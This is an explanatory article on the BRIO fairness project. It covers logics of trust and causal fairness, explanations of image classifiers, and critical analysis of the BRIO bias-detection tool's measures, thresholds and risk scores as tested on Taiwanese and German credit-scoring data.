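In an example from Ceragioli and Primiero, a bank has a credit-scoring model, M1, that performs well but discriminates against some subgroups. The bank trains a second model, M2, on the same data with different settings, and retrains M1 on data from a local branch to produce M3. Ceragioli and Primiero treat M2 and M3 as copies of M1 and ask when trust in an original extends to its copies. They use TNDPQ, a variant of TPTND whose judgements give the probability of an outcome for a person with listed characteristics.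 They define four relations, each for a single query.

| Relation to the original | Requirement on the copy |
|---|---|
| Justifiably trustworthy | It gives every possible output the same probability as the original does |
| Equally trustworthy | It matches the original on the outputs that matter for the purpose |
| Weakly trustworthy | It gives the relevant outputs at least the original's probability and has the same set of possible outputs |
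| Almost trustworthy | It gives the relevant outputs at least the original's probability, but its set of possible outputs may differ |

The weaker relations suit cases where one kind of error is much worse than another. For example, if a copy of a hepatitis test slightly overestimates the chance of serious disease, it may be good enough for deciding who needs further tests.

All four relations carry over from a copy to a copy of that copy. But the two weaker ones set no upper limit on overestimation, so each copy could overestimate serious disease a little more than the last, and the final one would still qualify even if it raised the alarm for nearly everyone. The relations also compare a copy only with its original, so a perfect copy of M1 would count as justifiably trustworthy even though it would discriminate exactly as M1 does.

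### Fairness as a rule of proof

The same logic can express fairness between individuals. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) calls an algorithm individually fair if it gives the same output to people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender. An auditor can check this from inputs and outputs alone, but finding out whether the program actually uses gender would require looking inside it.

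A model can pass this check for each of two attributes and still fail for the combination. Ceragioli and Primiero show this with 680 invented training cases and two unnamed attributes. If the attributes are gender and marital status, and the outcome is getting a loan, their figures become:

| | Married | Unmarried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90 of 100 (90%) | 180 of 240 (75%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
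| Men | 180 of 240 (75%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |

Women and men do equally well overall, as do married and unmarried people. A model trained on these cases would look fair if checked for gender or marital status alone, but it would disadvantage unmarried women and married men. A company could therefore hide unfair treatment by choosing which attributes to report.

In proof theory, the weakening rule lets someone add an assumption without changing the conclusion. Suppose a 27-year-old applicant has a 0.60 probability of getting a loan. If adding "female" to the description leaves the probability at 0.60, weakening is valid in this case and the model is fair to this applicant with respect to gender. Ceragioli and Primiero test whether the step is valid using a causal graph, which shows which features influence which. Gender and the loan decision must not be directly linked, and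 the applicant's known characteristics must block every indirect path between them.

This saves the auditor from comparing every combination of features, but someone has to supply the graph. That person can leave out a direct link from gender to the decision only if they already know that the model does not use gender directly. With an opaque model, finding that out would take the statistical comparisons that the graph was meant to avoid.

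A companion paper, *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025), covers counterfactual fairness, which means that a model would have treated a person the same way if their protected attribute had been different. Changing only the entry for gender does not test this, because gender also affects job opportunities and income. Ceragioli and Primiero therefore change the attribute, discard every feature that depends on it, and run the model on what remains. In their example, a married man with a doctorate, five years' experience and an income of 65,000 has a 0.60 probability of getting a loan. To test what would have happened if he had been divorced, they drop his income and experience and keep his gender, test score and degree. The probability is again 0.60, so the model passes for this man and this change. A different probability would have been hard to interpret,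 since a model may give a lower one simply because the applicant's income is missing.

These papers came out as BRIO was ending or shortly afterwards. Part I credits another ministry project, SMARTEST, which is about digital twins (simulations of real equipment or processes).

### Explaining images by their parts

The Naples researchers wanted to explain programs' decisions, which frequency tests don't do. Andrea Apicella, Salvatore Giugliano, Francesco Isgrò and Roberto Prevete published their method for image classifiers in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2022. It explains decisions in terms of middle-level features, such as whole regions of a picture, an approach BRIO's plan had proposed.

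Their method uses an auto-encoder, a program that reduces an image to a short list of features and then rebuilds the image from that list. The researchers connect the rebuilding half to the classifier, so that the classifier's score depends on the features instead of the pixels. They then trace the score backwards through the combined network to calculate how much each feature contributed. If the features are regions of the picture, the explanation for the label "cat" might show that the ears and muzzle contributed a lot and the sofa very little. A large contribution from the sofa would suggest that the classifier was relying on furniture to identify cats.

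Different auto-encoders produce different features, so the method can explain one decision in several ways. The group tested it on two image datasets with three types of feature and found the results encouraging. Having several explanations is useful if different users need different ones, but each user then has to decide which to rely on.

The method also deals with a different kind of opacity from TPTND. It helps when engineers can inspect a model but cannot make sense of what they see. Tracing a score backwards requires access to the classifier's internal numbers, which a bank's outside auditor may not have.

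Members of the unit later worked on explaining blood glucose predictions for people with type 1 diabetes, and on training networks so that their inner layers separate the classes more clearly. Middle-level features are less useful for lending models than for image models, because applicants already understand inputs such as age, income and past defaults.

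## The BRIO software and its tests on credit data

The BRIO tool takes a table in which each row is a person and each column a feature, and reports any gap between groups that exceeds a set threshold. *BRIOxAlkemy* (Coraglia, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2023) described the first version, which only detected gaps. A year later the team added a module that turns these gaps into a risk score.

### How the tool compares groups

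The user uploads a dataset together with the model's outputs, for example a list of loan applicants with a column showing whom the model approved. The user then selects the output to examine and a sensitive feature, such as age, and chooses between two comparisons. The first compares the outputs for one group with those for another, such as applicants under 30 with older ones. The second compares each group's outputs with a reference distribution that the user supplies, such as a 70% approval rate. The second comparison resembles the trust rule in TPTND, which the developers name among the tool's foundations.

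This comparison tests for statistical parity, meaning that every group gets each output equally often. The tool does not use data on whether each borrower repaid (the ground truth), so it gives the same result whether a bank refuses young applicants because they default more often or for no reason.

When the tool finds a gap, it can repeat the comparison within subgroups of people who share other features. For example, if a model approves young applicants less often than old ones, the user can compare young and old applicants with the same credit history. If the gap disappears, credit history may explain it. The user decides which features count as legitimate explanations. The developers also used this check to look for gaps that cancel out in the whole population, as they do for unmarried women in Ceragioli and Primiero's invented example. By default, the tool skips subgroups of fewer than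 30 people.

The tool ranks the violations it finds in subgroups from most to least severe. It has no function for correcting a model, because the list does not necessarily show what caused a violation.

### Measuring a gap

The tool offers three ways to measure how far apart two probability distributions, P and Q, are:

```
Total variation distance:     TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|
Kullback-Leibler divergence:  KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log2(P(x) / Q(x))
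Jensen-Shannon divergence:    JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),  where M = (P + Q)/2
```

Each sum runs over the possible outputs x, such as "approve" and "refuse". For two outputs, the total variation distance is the difference in approval rates. The Kullback-Leibler divergence treats P and Q differently, so the tool uses it to compare a group with a reference. Because it has no upper limit, the tool rescales it to 1 − exp(−KL), which lies between 0 and 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each group's distribution with the average of the two and gives the same result in either order.

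Whether the tool finds bias can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose a bank approves 70% of older applicants and 60% of younger ones. The tool has a strict setting, "high", and a more tolerant one, "low", which puts the automatic threshold between 0.0275 and 0.05.

| Measure | Value for 70% and 60% | Result on "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | Flagged |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.008 | Passes |
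| Kullback-Leibler, rescaled, with 70% as the reference | 0.031 | Depends on the number and size of the groups |

The developers noted that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is never larger than the total variation distance and suggested it for preliminary analyses. But the tool applies the same threshold range to both, so a bank could make a clean result more likely by choosing the Jensen-Shannon divergence. When the rate for older applicants is 70%, for example, the divergence stays below even the strictest "low" threshold until the rate for younger applicants falls to about 51%.

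If a feature has more than two groups, the tool compares every pair and combines the results. For approval rates of 70%, 68% and 50%, the total variation distances are 0.02, 0.18 and 0.20. The user can use the largest distance, the smallest (which would pass) or the average (0.13). The first version also calculated the standard deviation, which shows whether the bias is spread evenly or concentrated in a few pairs.

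### The automatic threshold

A user can set the threshold by hand or let the tool calculate it:

```
ε = (n_C · n_D) · m + (1 − n_C · n_D) · M
```

Here m and M are the lower and upper ends of the range, which runs from 0.005 to 0.0275 on "high" and from 0.0275 to 0.05 on "low". n_C is the number of groups, and n_D is the number of people in the two groups being compared. The threshold is stricter when there are more groups, because bias may be spread thinly across them, and when the groups are larger, because their statistics are more precise. The formula stays within the range only if the product of n_C and n_D lies between 0 and 1, so the counts must first be rescaled, but the published descriptions omit this step.

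The adjustment for group size is too small to rule out chance. Suppose a subgroup contains 30 men and 30 women, and the model approves 65% of each in the long run. In samples this small, the two approval rates will differ by more than five percentage points about two times in three. In those cases, the total variation distance would exceed every automatic threshold, even though the model treats men and women alike. By comparison, the 95% threshold used for TPTND in the coin example would be about 0.18 for 30 runs. The tool lists the group size, divergence and threshold for each comparison, so a careful user can discount such alerts. It does not provide a margin of error.

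### From violations to a risk score

Coraglia, Genco and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool*, introduced the score. It starts with a hazard value R for each test of a sensitive feature, which adds up the violations among the main groups and their subgroups:

```
R = Σ δ · q · ∛ε · ∛|e| · w
```

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | 1 if the comparison exceeds its threshold, otherwise 0 |
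| q | The share of all people in the data who belong to the groups compared |
| ε | The threshold, so that exceeding a lenient threshold counts for more |
| e | The distance between the divergence and the threshold |
| w | A weight that depends on the chosen kind of fairness |

If the user chooses group fairness, w is higher for gaps between broad groups, such as all women and all men. If the user chooses individual fairness, w is higher for gaps between people who are alike in many other respects. The overall risk is the average of the hazard values from all the tests.

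The cube roots make the score rise steeply just above the threshold and more slowly as the gap widens. With a threshold of 0.04, everyone included and w set to 1, the ten-point gap in approval rates gives a hazard value of about 0.13. Doubling the gap to 20 points raises the value only to 0.19. A gap of 4 points, equal to the threshold, scores 0, but a gap of 4.1 points scores 0.03.

Coraglia and colleagues base the formula on the classical idea of risk as likelihood times damage. The factor q resembles exposure in the Politecnico group's analysis, but nothing in the formula corresponds to vulnerability, so a refused mortgage and a refused store card would get the same score.

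### The Taiwanese card data

The developers first tried the tool on data about credit card holders in Taiwan. They trained three models to predict default. The "strong" model combined 200 decision trees, the "weak" one combined 10, and the "lame" one was a single tree two levels deep.

All three models passed the comparison of men and women on the "low" setting. The total variation distance was 0.0138 for the strong model, 0.0158 for the weak one and 0.0278 for the lame one. Coraglia and colleagues describe 0.0278 as considerably smaller than the other two and the strong model's distance as the largest. They conclude that more powerful models tend to produce more skewed predictions. The printed numbers are in the opposite order, so either they or the conclusion must be wrong. The lame model would have failed on the "high" setting, where no automatic threshold exceeds 0.0275.

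Another test compared men and women with the same repayment status. The gap for the lame model fell to zero in every subgroup. The developers attributed this to the model's inability to use repayment status, but it more likely did use it, because a two-level tree can use very few features and repayment status was the strongest predictor. If the tree relied on it almost entirely, everyone with the same status would get the same prediction, whatever their gender. The overall gap would then reflect differences between men's and women's repayment records, which the subgroup check is meant to uncover.

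All three models produced alerts for education, and repayment status produced far larger distances than gender or education. The developers doubted that education or repayment status was a sensible choice of sensitive feature for these tests, but the tool measures a gap for whatever feature the user selects. None of the models had a known, deliberately introduced bias, so the tests cannot show how often the tool misses unfair treatment or raises a false alarm.

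### A "sufficiently fair" model

The group's 2024 evaluation used the German Credit dataset, a standard benchmark with 1,000 borrowers, 20 features and a record of who defaulted. The group built a scorecard, a model that gives points for each feature and adds them up, and counted a score of 550 or more as good. The scorecard separated defaulters from non-defaulters reasonably well. Its AUC was 0.8, so it would rank a randomly chosen non-defaulter above a randomly chosen defaulter 80% of the time.

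The group examined gender, age and nationality (whether the borrower was a foreign worker) using the Jensen-Shannon divergence at the "high" setting. They ran the tool once on the model's outputs and once on the recorded defaults to see whether the model was more unequal than its data.

| | Recorded defaults | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, hazard value | 0.00165 | 0.00226 | +37% |
| Age, hazard value | 0.00617 | 0.00946 | +53% |
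| Nationality, hazard value | 0.01054 | 0.00720 | −32% |
| Overall risk | 0.00566 | 0.00584 | +3% |

Coraglia and colleagues judged the model "sufficiently fair" because it added no significant bias to what was already in the data. They based this judgment on the overall figure, in which the improvement for nationality offsets the deterioration for gender and age. But better treatment of foreign workers does not help a young applicant. The improvement for nationality is also doubtful, because the tool displayed a warning during that test that some groups were empty.

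The choice of baseline also favours the model, because a model that exactly reproduced biased lending records would pass. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison becomes less reliable when some groups are poorly represented in the data.

They then examined what fairness might cost the bank. They estimated profit as the interest from accepted customers who repaid, minus provisions (money set aside for losses). Provisions were the total amount lent, multiplied by the share of bad loans and by 0.2. If a bank lends €1 million and 10% of its loans are bad, it sets aside €20,000. The 0.2 is an assumption, and the group listed several factors it does not account for, including the loan's length and the type of product.

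Neither profit nor the difference in risk between model and data rose or fell steadily as the researchers moved the cutoff score. They judged that a cutoff of about 620 gave a very good balance. This suggests that a bank may be able to reduce unfairness by changing its cutoff, without retraining the model. The bank would still have to check the cutoff on new customers, since one that works well for these 1,000 borrowers may not work for others.

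### The same data, a different verdict

The second German study, published the same year, reached a much less favourable result. In *Bias Amplification Chains in ML-based Systems with an Application to Credit Scoring*, Buda, Coraglia and colleagues asked at what stage a system becomes more biased. In their chain, bias can enter when people select the training data from the population, when the model meets cases unlike those it was trained on, and when the model produces its predictions. They measured the first and last of these stages.

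For the last link, the researchers ran the tool on the recorded defaults and on the model's predictions, again with the Jensen-Shannon divergence set to "high". They added up the hazard values for the main groups and all the subgroups to get a cumulative value.

| Sensitive feature | Recorded defaults | Model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.0512 | 0.1480 | 189% |
| Gender | 0 | 0.1673 | Undefined |
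| Marital status | 0 | 0.1673 | Undefined |

They concluded that the model had introduced bias against groups that the data did not disadvantage. But a hazard value of zero means only that every gap stayed below its threshold. Because of the cube root, a gap that moves just past its threshold adds a noticeable amount, so a jump from zero can exaggerate the change.

The two studies made different choices at almost every step.

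| | Coraglia and colleagues | Buda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age groups | Up to 27, 27–37, 37–47, over 47 | Up to 24, 25–39, 40–59, over 60 |
| Third sensitive feature | Nationality | Marital status |
| Features defining the subgroups | Six, including savings and property | Two: credit history and guarantors |
| Basis of the verdict | Average across features | Sum for each feature |

The choice of subgroups matters because, by default, subgroups with fewer than 30 people contribute nothing to the tool's score. The later study used two features, with five and three values, which makes 15 subgroups. Adding four more features, as in the earlier study, makes at least 240 possible combinations for 1,000 borrowers. Most of these combinations would include fewer than 30 people. The model's hazard value for gender was 74 times higher in the later study than in the earlier one, so hazard values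 from differently designed tests are not comparable, even for the same dataset.

The studies reached opposite conclusions, but in both, the model was more unequal than the data for age and gender. The earlier study's conclusion was milder because it averaged these features with nationality, which the later study left out.

### What is wrong with the German data

For the first link in the chain, Buda and colleagues compared the training data with the German population in 2024. The tool reported violations for gender, age and marital status, with divergences of 0.1005, 0.3812 and 0.0300 respectively. Women made up 30% of the training data but 51% of the population, and people over 60 made up 5% of the training data but 30% of the population.

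But the borrowers in the dataset are from 1973 to 1975, when there were two German states. Buda and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch and said they could not find good population data for the right period. They regarded it as incidental because they wanted to demonstrate a method. The population figures also include children, who do not take out bank loans, so even a perfect sample of borrowers would differ from them. A better reference would be the people who were eligible for a loan or applied for one.

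The dataset also records every woman as married, separated, divorced or widowed. A bank is unlikely to have had no single women among its borrowers, so this suggests an error in how the data were coded. Buda and colleagues cite a 2019 report by Ulrike Grömping that sets out to correct this widely used dataset. If the column is wrong, the gender results in both German studies may not reflect gender.

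Buda and colleagues use the same peculiarity to explain why the hazard values for gender and marital status match to 14 decimal places, but it cannot be the full explanation. If 30% of borrowers are women and 46% are or have been married, then 16% are men who are or have been married. The two features therefore divide the borrowers differently, so their hazard values should differ visibly. Such close agreement suggests that the test compared the same two groups twice.

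### Later versions and other tools

In 2023 the developers planned two more modules, one for risk and one for opacity. The risk module appeared the next year. The opacity module, which they described as under development, was to use techniques related to feature weighting, which estimates how much each feature influences a model's result. There is no sign that they released it. *Logics for algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, a page from the Milan logic group LUCI, describes the software as covering data fairness, model fairness and risk. Primiero's 2025 talk about the tool, announced by Politecnico di Milano, also covered only bias and risk.

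It is also unclear whether the current version is open source. BRIO released the first version as open source, and Buda and colleagues link to that code in a footnote, but their main text calls the software proprietary. Possibly the original code remains public while MIRAI develops its own version.

Finance has remained the main field of application. The University of Milan lists a 2025 chapter in Italian on detecting and reducing bias in credit scoring with the BRIO method. An IUSS Pavia catalogue lists another 2025 chapter, *Assessing the Risk of Discrimination with BRIO*, about a case from the financial sector. Primiero also wrote a chapter on BRIO and the role of logic in building fair AI for a volume CNR published in 2026.

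Coraglia and colleagues knew of no earlier tool that combined the results for all the chosen sensitive features into one measure of risk. Other toolkits make different comparisons. MAMMOth's *Fairness Analysis Examples* describes a test of whether benefits such as a model's accuracy are equal across groups, including combined groups such as Black women. Because the BRIO tool does not need the ground truth, which is required to measure accuracy, it is easier to use when nobody yet knows who will repay, but it cannot detect that a model makes more mistakes about one group than another. MAMMOth also provides a default threshold, developed in consultation with others, and tells users to adjust it for new social or legal settings, whereas BRIO sets its threshold automatically without considering the social or legal setting.

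### Banking guidance and the limits of testing outputs

The 2024 evaluation presents the tool as a guide to aligning with recent rules on AI in lending, including the AI Act. It quotes a January 2020 European Banking Authority report on big data and advanced analytics, which it calls guidelines, for the requirement that a model protect groups against "(direct or indirect) discrimination". The evaluation does not argue that a low risk score proves compliance, and the tool has no cutoff score for compliance.

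Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute such as gender. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that disadvantages a group without good reason. The tool can provide evidence of the disadvantage, for instance by showing that a model approves fewer women than men with the same credit history. Because it tests only outputs, it cannot show whether the model uses gender itself or whether the bank has a good reason for the difference.

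In its July 2026 discussion paper, *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, the French banking and insurance supervisor ACPR describes the central problem as how to distinguish between people by their level of risk, which the business depends on, without treating them unfairly. Firms must make choices about sensitive variables, groups, metrics and thresholds. ACPR (2026) concludes that these choices "cannot be entirely standardised" and must suit the context, the data and the purpose.

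The two German studies show why such choices need justification. A bank that submitted only the first could report a sufficiently fair model, while a critic citing the second could report that age-related bias had nearly tripled. A supervisor would need to see the age groups, subgroups, measure and threshold behind each figure, and preferably the results under several alternatives. To find the cause of a gap, the supervisor would also need the repayment records and access to the model.
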